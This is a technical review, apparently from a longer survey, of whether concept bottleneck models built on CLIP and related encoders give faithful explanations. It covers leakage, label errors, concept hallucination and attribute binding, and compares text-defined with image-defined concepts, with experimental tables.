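Random vectors are the extreme case of leakage. Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and recognises a cardinal when $a_1 - 2a_2$ is positive. Someone replaces the two numbers with two arbitrary "concepts":

$$\text{"crest"} = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad \text{"red breast"} = a_1 - a_2$$

The final layer can recover the original rule exactly, since

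$$a_1 - 2a_2 = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{"crest"} + \tfrac{4}{3}\,\text{"red breast"}$$

Accuracy doesn't change, and the explanation now reports that a crest counts slightly against a cardinal.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. Take any linear classifier with weights w on a d-dimensional embedding, and replace the embedding with k random concept scores. The average squared error of the best linear approximation is at most

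$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings in their most variable direction. With a 512-dimensional embedding, 256 random concepts halve this limit and 512 reduce it to zero.

Fewer concepts may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a network's activations often vary in far fewer than d independent ways. If they lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are almost certain to determine them exactly. For a basis U of that subspace and a random matrix P, the scores are $c = Pa$, and the original activations are

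$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication. The final layer can apply the network's original classifier to these recovered activations. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with concepts from labelled images, ConceptNet or GPT-3.5 were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. The error of a linear decoder trained to reconstruct the activations also fell as the number of random concepts grew, which the explanation predicts.

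Recovering the activations takes many weights, so limiting the weights makes random concepts less useful. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models that each have an average of five non-zero weights per class. Their model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from images that the object detector Grounding DINO has labelled using text prompts.

| Dataset and image encoder | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
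|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit helps but doesn't solve the problem. On CUB with a ResNet-18 encoder, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by more than 15 points.

Using few weights per class makes a short explanation more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions changed, so a list of its top five concepts would have omitted much of what determined those predictions. VLG-CBM already had about five weights per class, and only 0.12% of its predictions changed.

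Srivastava and colleagues suggest that CLIP's modality gap causes concept scores to encode unintended information, a problem called leakage. Their theorem gives a simpler explanation, since random vectors produce leakage without any text encoder. Leakage therefore doesn't require a gap, and the researchers don't test whether the gap makes it worse.

### Learning a concept from the wrong images

Accuracy can't show whether a concept layer is faithful, so Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the layer itself. They identify two ways it can learn the wrong thing. The first is covariate shift, in which the images used to teach a concept differ from the task's images but the concept's meaning stays the same. For example, a vector for "striped" learned from fabric swatches may respond to woven texture and fail on a striped bird.

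They adapt a standard result on learning across datasets:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the concept layer's errors on the task images and on the images it learned from. Ω allows for the limited number of examples, and λ is the error of the best concept layer for both sets together, which they treat as negligible. The remaining term measures how different the two sets are. To estimate it, they train a classifier to tell the sets apart and convert its error rate ε into

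$$\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

The estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it never errs. It is practical because it requires no concept labels for the task images. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on artificial images and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with Broden, a collection of images with concept labels. The comparisons included matched sets, where the estimate and the loss are both near zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

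The estimate would be a poor way to judge the modality gap. A classifier can separate CLIP's image and text embeddings almost perfectly, so $\hat d$ would be close to 2 and would add about 1 to the bound. The error can't exceed 1 for scores between 0 and 1, so the bound would be uninformative.

### Learning from the wrong labels

The other source of failure is systematic label error. Several methods avoid covariate shift by training on the task images, with concept labels from a model such as CLIP in place of human labels. Let c̃(x) be the model's label for an image and c*(x) the true one. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider a linear concept layer that fits the model's labels as well as possible, and ask whether training on the true labels would change it. The gradient, which gives the direction of that change, is proportional to

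$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\big]$$

This is the average product of the label error and each of the network's activations f(x). It is zero if the labels are correct. It is also zero if the errors average to zero at every level of activation, because the effects of errors on similar images then cancel out in the concept vector.

Randomly flipped labels don't quite satisfy this condition, because the error can only be negative where a concept is present and positive where it is absent. They are still harmless, for a related reason. If a quarter of the "crest" labels are flipped at random, the labels average 0.75 for birds with a crest and 0.25 for birds without one. A concept layer that learns these averages is less confident than it should be, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

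Systematic errors don't cancel. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a boat in every image that contains water. The model labels every empty lake "boat", and no similar image has an opposite error, so the concept layer learns to detect water. Adding more images of the same kind would reinforce the error.

### The Elements test

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured both failures using Elements, a set of artificial images in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network on images with several objects, froze it, and added concept bottlenecks to classify single objects, such as a red striped square. With 36 classes, random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

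Each concept layer was tested with two final classifiers. The learned classifier was trained on the layer's scores, so it could adapt to their errors. The oracle classifier applied the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Oracle classifier | Learned classifier |
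|---|---|---|---|
| task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| images where every object has the concept | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| images where at least one object has the concept | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| out-of-domain images | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| task images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| task images, CLIP text-similarity labels | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| task images, DINOv3 text-similarity labels | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
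| task images, Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The oracle classifier reached only 21% accuracy with concepts from out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns, and 4% with Grounding DINO's labels, which is barely better than guessing. The learned classifiers were at least 99% accurate throughout, so their accuracy did not reveal these failures. Random label noise did almost no damage, as the theory predicts. The concept layer trained on noisy labels agreed with only 75% of those labels but with 98% of the true ones.

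Concept accuracy and oracle accuracy can differ greatly. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts, and exactly three of them apply to any object. A detector that always answered "absent" would then score at least 0.70, which is higher than CLIP's 0.56. Grounding DINO's 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because it rarely detected most of the concepts.

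The opposite pattern, with a concept accuracy of 0.70 and an oracle accuracy of 0.99, probably comes from a misplaced threshold. Those concept vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with reference vectors learned from the task images, so their directions were nearly right. A single object may produce lower scores than the groups of objects in the training images, so the scores could all fall on the "absent" side of the threshold while still ranking the concepts correctly.

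The cosine with a reference vector is not a reliable test either. The concept layer trained with random noise was 98% accurate, but its vectors had an average cosine of only 0.02 with the reference. A vector can contain large components along which the images hardly vary, and these lower the cosine but barely affect the scores. So a large angle between an image feature and a text feature for baseball is, on its own, weak evidence that the two would score photographs differently.

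Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling models by the average correlation between their errors and the network's activations. Grounding DINO ranked best because it had the lowest correlation, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But it had by far the lowest oracle accuracy of the three, so such small differences in correlation are a poor basis for choosing a model.

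They also found that leakage and concept faithfulness are separate problems. On NICC, an existing measure of leakage, the concept layer trained on true labels from the task scored 0.56, while the layer trained on out-of-domain images scored 0.41. The first layer's concept scores matched their names almost perfectly, but its learned classifier still used extra information in them.

The Elements results don't isolate the effect of the modality gap. CLIP's labels could be poor because its image encoder handles geometric shapes badly, because its text encoder represents "striped" badly, or because the gap distorts comparisons between image and text embeddings. Grounding DINO's labels don't come from CLIP's shared space, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its errors to the difference between natural photographs and shapes on a white background. The out-of-domain concepts came from correctly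 labelled images, which shows that taking concepts from images doesn't guarantee faithful scores. A test of the gap would keep CLIP's image embeddings fixed and compare concept vectors from words with those from labelled images for the same task.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO with human labels for 50 concepts in CUB's natural photographs. All three models' errors correlated with the network's activations to a statistically significant degree, while randomly flipped labels did not. The errors are therefore systematic on real birds too. But with thousands of photographs, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so this result doesn't show how inaccurate the concept scores become.

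## Do text-defined concept scores track what is in the image?

Among photographs of cardinals, "crest" should score higher when the crest is visible than when a leaf covers it. If the score is equally high for every cardinal, it reflects the species rather than whether the crest is visible, although it can still support accurate classification. CLIP's text similarities labelled artificial shapes poorly. How well they label photographs is harder to judge, because few tests compare images of the same class with and without the concept.

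### From a list of phrases to a score

Later methods followed two from 2023. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reuses these prompts and prints their worked examples, which list a pond, a net and a rod among the things seen around a tench, a freshwater fish. The initial concept list therefore includes context.

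Label-free CBM then trains a layer on top of an image network so that each output imitates CLIP's similarity to one phrase. Let $q_j$ hold the layer's outputs for phrase j across the training images, and let $p_j$ hold CLIP's similarities for the same images. After shifting and scaling both to mean zero and standard deviation one, training maximises

$$\frac{q_j^3\cdot p_j^3}{\lVert q_j^3\rVert\,\lVert p_j^3\rVert}$$

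Cubing each entry gives more weight to images with extreme scores. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the gap vector's length, so the layer learns only how CLIP's scores for a phrase vary from image to image.

LaBo (*Language in a Bottle*; Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2023) prompts GPT-3 to describe how each class looks, selects some of the phrases, and passes CLIP's similarities between the image and those phrases directly to a linear layer.

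Both methods need labelled images of the classes. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by using a bank of about five million noun phrases taken from captions. For each image, the method retrieves the 2,048 phrases with the highest cosine similarity and rebuilds the image embedding as a weighted sum of the phrase embeddings. The calculation is nearly the same as SpLiCE's, but it doesn't centre the embeddings and it allows negative weights, so an explanation can include "NOT maltese dog terrier". The method then predicts the class whose name is closest to the rebuilt embedding. Yamaguchi and colleagues set λ, the penalty on the weights, so that just over 10% of the retrieved phrases kept a non-zero weight. Each explanation therefore has about 200 phrases, which is far more than anyone would read.

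EZPC, the method that Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, splits a zero-shot score into one contribution per concept. With x for the image embedding, t for the embedding of a class name and $a_j$ for the direction of concept j, the score is

$$\sum_j (x\cdot a_j)(a_j\cdot t) = x^{\top}AA^{\top}t$$

The directions start as the text embeddings of phrases from Label-free CBM, with 4,751 phrases for ImageNet. Training then adjusts the directions so that the sum reproduces CLIP's class probabilities, while a penalty keeps them near their starting points.

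Multimodal CBM learns to score images from object detections instead of CLIP's image-text similarities. The detector, OWLv2, searches each training image for the concept phrases listed for its class, and a layer on CLIP's image encoder learns to predict what the detector found. A second layer scores the class name, or any other text, on the same concepts.

### Does it matter which words are used?

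Zero-shot classification gave an early sign that text-defined concept scores may not track what is in the image. Researchers had raised CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions to the class name, such as "a hen, which has a red comb", and averaging the similarities over several descriptions. *Waffling Around for Performance* (Roth, Kim et al., 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and character strings, and accuracy improved by a similar amount on many datasets.

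The gain from descriptions is therefore poor evidence that CLIP detected a red comb in the image, since averaging over varied prompts can help regardless of what text they add. But the random prompts still contained the class name, so the result doesn't show that descriptions have no effect on CLIP's scores when used without it.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* later tested whether concept names matter. When the researchers raised the image scores of every concept labelled as present, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When they shuffled which concept each label referred to, the same edit left ImageNet accuracy at 81.1% and cut CUB accuracy to 53.5%, so the model doesn't treat the concepts as interchangeable.

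However, the detector searches an image only for phrases from the correct class's list. If the test images were labelled this way too, their labels contain information about the class. Raising the scores of phrases on the cardinal list would favour "cardinal" even if some of those features were not visible.

### Photographs with and without the concept

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this more directly by looking for concept hallucination, in which a model infers from context that a concept is present or absent. For each test, they chose a concept, a class strongly linked to it, and a second class without it. They compared CLIP's average score for the concept on three sets of images and repeated the random sampling ten times.

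The concepts were mostly parts, such as tails and beaks in CUB, and arches and domes in MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept had the higher average score. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

| Data | Linked class, concept present | Linked class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
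|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

Within the linked class, the average score differed by at most 0.17 between images with and without the concept. Among images without the concept, changing the class changed the average score by 1.4 to 4.4. CLIP's score for "tail" evidently depends more on the kind of animal than on whether its tail is in the photograph.

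Chance would give a failure rate of 0.50. The rates of 0.40 are not much better, even though averaging over images reduces noise and should make any small, consistent advantage easy to see.

Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is confounded, because photographs in which a part is missing include many more close-ups, and close-ups tend to score higher. CLIP might respond a little to the tail, but the effect of the close-ups might cancel out that response. Matching the photographs by how much of the frame the animal fills would show how much of the failure remains.

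Their remedy, CHILI, changes how the image encoder's parts contribute to the score. The CLIP score is approximately a sum of contributions $A_{i,l,h}$, one for each image patch i, layer l and attention head h. CHILI first smooths each head's map of contributions with a median filter, which removes isolated patches with extreme values. It then gives each head the weight

$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\right]$$

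Here IoU is the overlap between the region where the head's contributions are above average and the region inside the concept's true outline, divided by their combined area. The average is over training images with known outlines, and α controls how quickly the weight rises with the overlap. A head whose contributions are usually concentrated on the named part gets more weight than one whose contributions are concentrated on the surroundings.

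The next table shows how well the scores separate images with the concept from images without it, within the linked class. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that also looks for the heads responsible for hallucination.

| Data | AUC, CLIP score | AUC, locate-then-correct | AUC, CHILI | Classifier accuracy, CLIP score | Classifier accuracy, CHILI |
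|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.587 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.566 | 0.596 | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 65.1% | 64.9% |

CHILI helps, but its AUC of 0.53 to 0.60 is still close to chance. It also needs outlines of the concepts, which removes much of the convenience of defining them with text. The gain may be small partly because each head has one weight for the whole image, so a highly weighted head's response to the background still affects the score.

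The accuracy columns show that classification depends little on whether the concept scores track what is in the image. A bottleneck using the ordinary CLIP scores correctly identified 65.1% of the CUB birds, even though those scores were no better than chance at telling whether a part was visible.

### Evidence in favour of text-defined scores

EZPC's most impressive result is a pointing accuracy of 96.7%, the share of images in which the patch with the highest concept score lies on the bird. This result is for one concept, "a blue-gray body", in one of CUB's 200 species, the indigo bunting. CUB has about 60 photographs per species, so 96.7% corresponds to about 58 successes and two misses.

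The test uses the outline of the whole bird, so a direction that responded to birds in general would pass it. For comparison, Ozdemir and colleagues tested "a red face", which pointed to the bird in only 1.7% of the photographs, so the direction for the blue-gray body isn't interchangeable with every other direction. But only about half of the blue-gray body direction's total activation fell inside the bird's outline, and these photographs don't show what happens when the body is hidden or has a different colour.

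EZPC's explanations also mix what is in the image with what suits the class. For a photograph of the sea, the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible. The formula makes such errors easy, because each contribution multiplies an image score by a class score. With invented numbers:

| Concept | Image score | Class score for "sea" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
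| "a pier" (visible) | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.138 |
| "a hammock" (not visible) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.143 |

The pier fits the picture better, but the hammock ranks higher because of its association with the word "sea". Listing the image scores separately would at least let a reader see this.

Ozdemir and colleagues also report that the learned directions have an average cosine of 0.65 with the text embeddings of their own phrases, and conclude that the directions keep their meaning. But the text embeddings of different phrases have an average cosine of 0.69 with one another, so a learned direction is, on average, less similar to its own phrase than two different phrases are. A better check would be whether each direction has a higher cosine with its own phrase than with the other phrases.

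The shared component in the text embeddings probably also explains EZPC's low scores before training. With the original phrase embeddings as its directions, EZPC scored 1.3% on the 80 ImageNet classes reserved for training and 0% on 20 others. A model that gave every image the same answer, one of the 80 classes, would get these scores. When thousands of directions point roughly the same way, the sum depends mostly on how close each class name is to the average phrase, which doesn't vary with the image.

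The accuracy regained through training is weak evidence that the concepts are right. If $AA^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the sum ranks the classes exactly as CLIP does, whatever the directions mean. A large set of random directions nearly meets this condition. Giving more weight to matching CLIP's predictions raised accuracy but added unrelated concepts to the explanations.

Deletion tests give some support for EZPC's model faithfulness, but not for its concept faithfulness. Removing the ten concepts with the largest contributions changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The ranking therefore picks out concepts that affect predictions, but removing every concept in a ten-item explanation still left most predictions unchanged. EZPC also explains its own predictions rather than CLIP's. The two agreed on 92.9% of images from a 100-class version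 of ImageNet, but only 72.4% on the full set.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured whether rebuilding an image from phrases, as zero-shot CBMs do, brings it closer to the class names. The distance fell by about half, from 1.74 × 10⁻³ to 0.86 × 10⁻³. Only the ratio is informative, because these values are hundreds of times smaller than the gap of 0.82 in OpenAI's CLIP and so must use a different scale.

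The reduction is also close to inevitable, because the rebuilt embedding is a weighted sum of text embeddings and should therefore lie nearer to other text embeddings than the image embedding does. If the 2,048 phrases span the space and λ is zero, the sum can reproduce the image embedding exactly, and the gap returns. So halving the distance doesn't show whether the chosen phrases describe the picture.

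Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap explains why their model was slightly more accurate than ordinary zero-shot CLIP across 12 datasets (54.3% against 53.7%). But accuracy on birds was practically unchanged, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.3% with the largest OpenCLIP encoder they tried.

They also scored the top ten concepts with SigLIP. The zero-shot model's phrases scored higher for similarity to the images (0.63) than those of Label-free CBM (0.55) or LaBo (0.54). But SigLIP also learned from images and captions, so if both models associate hammocks with the sea, SigLIP will give "hammock" a high score for a picture of the sea even if there is no hammock in it.

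### Comparing model labels with human labels

Human labels avoid this circularity. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) compared expert annotations with labels from vision-language models and found that the two could differ considerably, depending on the task.

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on bird photographs with 312 human-labelled attributes. Their zero-shot model had a concept accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 71.6% for a bottleneck trained on the human labels. CDM, a bottleneck that learns from CLIP's similarities which concepts to use for each image, reached only 45.6%. The phrases clearly carry some information about the attributes. However, when every member of a species shares an attribute, a model can gain accuracy by recognising the species, even if it can't tell whether the attribute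 is visible.

Detectors may provide better labels for photographs. In an audit for *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, people checked 453 pairs of concepts and images and judged 90.7% of the detector's positive labels correct. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't measure how many visible concepts the detector misses.

The same audit found a problem with the negative labels. The main version of the model treats every concept outside the class's list as absent, although the detector was never run on it. People checked a sample of these concepts that had high scores and judged 72.9% to be present. If "snow" were missing from the cardinal list, for example, it would count as absent in every snowy photograph of a cardinal. Leaving such concepts out of the training loss avoids this error and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only half a percentage point.

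### Attribute binding

Some concepts, such as "black wings", require CLIP to connect a colour with a part, which researchers call attribute binding. A bird with a black head and white wings should score low on this concept. A model that detects "black", "white", "head" and "wings" without connecting them treats the scene as a bag of words.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP matches colours to the right objects in artificial scenes with two objects. For example, an image of a red cube and a blue sphere was paired with the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP's accuracy at picking the correct caption was close to chance.

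For each type of object, they then trained separate linear classifiers to predict its colour, one from image embeddings and the other from caption embeddings. The test scenes contained combinations that were absent from training. The table also shows the results of their repair, which multiplies every caption embedding y by a single matrix M, so that the score becomes x · (My).

| Data | Correct caption, CLIP | Correct caption, with M | Attribute predicted from image | Attribute predicted from caption |
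|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple solids) | 58% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (pairs of animals) | 53% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions varied) | 50% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

PUG:SPARE is the best of these tests for animals. In PUG:SPAR, the object on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so the answer can be inferred from position alone.

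A classifier that knew both colours but not which object had which would be right about 56% of the time on CLEVR, where the two colours match in one scene out of eight, and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE. The actual results are far higher, so the image embeddings encode which colour belongs to which object. But this signal weakens as scenes get more crowded, and accuracy on images falls from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

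This failure arises because images and captions encode colour in different directions. Before the repair, the weights that identify colours in images and those that identify them in captions had an average cosine of only 0.09 to 0.20 across the three datasets, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 afterwards. An offset between the means can't cause the failure, because it changes an image's score with both captions by the same amount.

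The repair is less complete on real photographs. A matrix trained on MSCOCO raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 62% to 74% on the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, another benchmark. Some of this improvement may come from the captions alone. Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix to reject captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives, which often read oddly, so it could learn to lower the scores of odd captions regardless of the photograph. Without shuffled captions in training, accuracy on ARO's attribute test was only 64%.

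### Is the modality gap the cause?

Kazmierczak and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes hallucination to the modality gap, but they describe the gap as one modality containing more information than the other, and their experiments don't test this explanation. Several causes could produce misleading scores, and they predict different things:

| Possible cause | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
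| distance between the means | a phrase's score shifts equally for all images, so their order stays the same | cannot explain the failures on parts |
| image term | some photographs score higher for every phrase, and centring helps | untested on parts |
| class-level association | the score follows the class even when the part is hidden | fits the failures on parts |
| detail missing from captions | even a classifier trained on labelled image embeddings can't find the part | untested on parts, false for colours in simple scenes |
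| mismatched directions | a trained classifier succeeds where the phrase fails, and a linear map helps | true for colours in simple scenes |

The test with parts compares scores for one phrase across images, so the distance between the means can't produce a failure rate of 0.50. The image term can produce it, and close-ups might score high for every phrase. Kazmierczak and colleagues could check this without new data by subtracting each image's average score over many unrelated phrases and recomputing the failure rates.

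Binding problems are also unlikely to explain those failures, because finding a tail doesn't require connecting it to a colour. They are more likely to explain errors on phrases such as "black wings".

Class-level association fits the results best, but it describes the error more than it explains it. The image embedding may contain little information about the tail because of information imbalance, or the word's vector may miss the direction that records it. CHILI offers a small clue because it improved the scores without changing the word's vector. Some information about the part must therefore reach individual attention heads, but the rest of the encoder's output partly obscures it.

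A model can also hallucinate concepts when it doesn't directly compare CLIP's image and word vectors. Multimodal CBM mislabelled one photograph as a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. The concept could contribute only if the image layer, which was trained on detections, gave it a positive score. Changing the source of the labels therefore doesn't fully prevent hallucination, though one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

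Unlike the experiments on coloured objects, none of those on bird parts show whether a concept score fails because the image embedding lacks the information or because the word's vector points in the wrong direction. This could be tested by training a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to detect whether the tail is visible, using photographs of one species matched for camera distance. If the classifier succeeded where the word "tail" failed, the problem would be the word's vector, and centring or a linear map might correct it. If the classifier also failed, a different vector computed from the same embeddings would be unlikely to help.

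## Are concepts taken from images more faithful?

An image-level concept scores a photograph by comparing it with other images, so a text embedding that points in the wrong direction can't affect the score. This removes one possible cause of the failures on bird parts. The score can still be wrong if the image embedding doesn't record whether the part is visible, or if the images used to define the concept share other properties besides the one a reader has in mind. Experiments on image-level concepts usually measure accuracy, and only a few measure anything closer to faithfulness.

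### From image regions to a classifier

Prasse and colleagues, who created DCBM, claim that only image-level concepts allow true interpretability. To build concepts for a dataset like ImageNet, they take 50 random training images per class and use a segmentation or detection network to find regions in each image. They crop the rectangle around each region, so a photograph of a heron might yield crops of its beak, its legs and the reeds behind it. CLIP's image encoder embeds every crop, and k-means clustering sorts the embeddings into 2,048 groups. The average of each group is a concept vector. A linear layer then predicts the class from a photograph's scores on these vectors, with a penalty that pushes the layer's weights towards zero.

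Words can still help choose the regions. One version of DCBM finds them with Grounding DINO, using text prompts that include CUB's list of bird parts. The concepts remain image-level because their vectors come from the crops. This version is about as accurate as those that segment everything without prompts.

The crops differ from the photographs later scored against the concepts. A beak fills the frame in a crop but takes up a small part of an ordinary bird photograph, so the "beak" vector may partly represent close-ups. This is a form of covariate shift, even though both sets of images come from the same dataset.

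Rao and colleagues' model, DN-CBM, works with whole images. They train its SAE on the images of Conceptual Captions 3M, then, for each new task, train a sparse linear layer on the SAE's activations. They use the same dictionary for ImageNet, Places365 (photographs of scenes) and both CIFAR datasets. In one of their examples, strong activations for the features "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead the model to predict the class "ball pit".

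DCBM needs only about 50,000 images for ImageNet, compared with 3.3 million for DN-CBM. Drawing a different 50 images per class barely changed DCBM's ImageNet accuracy (77.4% to 77.5%), but the two samples could still have produced different concepts.

### Accuracy and changes of style

Prasse and colleagues compare concept models that use a large version of CLIP. For DCBM, the table gives the best of three versions on each dataset. The linear classifier uses the embeddings directly, without concepts.

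| Model | Source of concepts | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | text | 84.0% | – | – | 86.0% |
| CDM | text | 83.4% | 55.2% | – | 82.2% |
| Label-free CBM | text | – | 49.4% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| DN-CBM | images | 83.6% | 55.6% | – | 86.0% |
| DCBM | images | 77.9% | 52.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| linear classifier | none | 83.9% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

The source of the concepts doesn't predict accuracy. On ImageNet, text-based LaBo and image-based DN-CBM have almost the same accuracy, and DCBM is about six points behind both. On CUB, DCBM beats Label-free CBM by 2.3 points. Many of the figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of the gaps.

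Even in a perfectly controlled comparison, accuracy would be weak evidence that the concepts are faithful, because a classifier can also be accurate with enough random concepts. DCBM computes 2,048 concept scores from embeddings with 768 entries, so only the penalty on its weights limits how accurate it could be with random concepts.

DCBM does better when the style of the images changes. Prasse and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of its classes as paintings, embroidery, cartoons and so on. The table gives error rates on those 200 classes:

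| Model | Error on ImageNet photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 16.4% | 55.2% | 38.8 points |
| DCBM, SAM 2 regions | 21.1% | 48.5% | 27.4 points |
| DCBM, Grounding DINO regions | 22.6% | 47.2% | 24.6 points |
| DCBM, Mask R-CNN regions | 22.2% | 44.6% | 22.4 points |

Both models take their concepts from images, so the result isn't evidence that concepts from images are more faithful than concepts from text. It does show that how researchers extract image-level concepts matters. Cropping might help by reducing the influence of the background, but the two models also learned their concepts from different datasets.

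Another dataset, MIT-States, allows a rough comparison with text. It shows objects in varied states, such as ripe and mouldy tomatoes, and half of its test images show combinations absent from training. Zero-shot classification with class names reached 48.1%, compared with 43.3% for the best version of DCBM and 37.3% for the linear classifier. The zero-shot classifier doesn't explain its predictions with concepts, but its text vectors generalised better here than the models trained on the images.

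### Does the right picture light up?

Prasse and colleagues use the grid pointing game to check whether their concepts respond to the right evidence. They place a test image in a two-by-two grid with three images of other classes and take the five most important concepts for the test image. Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that raise a chosen score, then produces a heatmap for each concept. The main measure is the share of the heatmap that falls on the test image, which would be 0.25 by chance.

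The test image's share of the heatmap was 0.65 on Places365 and 0.34 on CUB. This was over five times the average share of the other images on Places365, but only about one and a half times on CUB. The paper also reports how often the heatmap's highest point fell on the test image, but its table gives 0.66 and 0.34 for the two datasets while its text gives 0.70 and 0.50.

The game gives higher scores to concepts that are specific to a class, whether or not they are faithful. All four pictures in a CUB grid show birds, so a perfect beak detector would respond to all four and score about 0.25. A "beak" concept that actually responded to the overall look of a cardinal could score much higher. Prasse and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they attribute the lower score on CUB to features that several species share. But the low score is then weak evidence about whether the concepts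 are right, and so is the high score on Places365.

The test also lacks a text-defined model. Running the same game with the phrases of Label-free CBM would at least show whether image-level concepts are easier to localise. The main evaluation doesn't include an intervention either, such as hiding a bird's crest to see whether the crest concept's score and the prediction change. Users can delete concepts before training the classifier, but this alone doesn't test whether the remaining explanations are faithful.

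### The ambulance example

DCBM correctly classifies one ImageNet photograph as an ambulance, but the concepts that mattered most to this prediction have names such as "med", "police", "kit" and "injection", none of which is visible in the photograph. Some of these could be bad names, since a cluster of red crosses might well be named "med". But Prasse and colleagues identify the second most important concept as a stethoscope, and conclude that stethoscopes lie close to ambulances in CLIP's image space.

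This is the same kind of error as concept hallucination in text-defined models, but the modality gap can't have caused it, because DCBM computes the score by comparing an image with other images and uses text only to name the concept. Prasse and colleagues acknowledge that all concept bottlenecks built on CLIP can show such spurious correlations, but argue that DCBM at least makes them visible. That is fair, although a reader still has to notice that the stethoscope is missing.

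The arithmetic of the explanation may make the problem worse. The average cosine between two photographs in OpenAI's CLIP is 0.47, so an image scores fairly high even on unrelated concepts. DCBM doesn't subtract this common part. With invented numbers, and with a concept's importance taken to be its weight times its score:

| Concept | Weight for "ambulance" | Score | Contribution | Contribution above average |
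|---|---|---|---|---|
| stethoscope (absent) | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| flashing light (visible) | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

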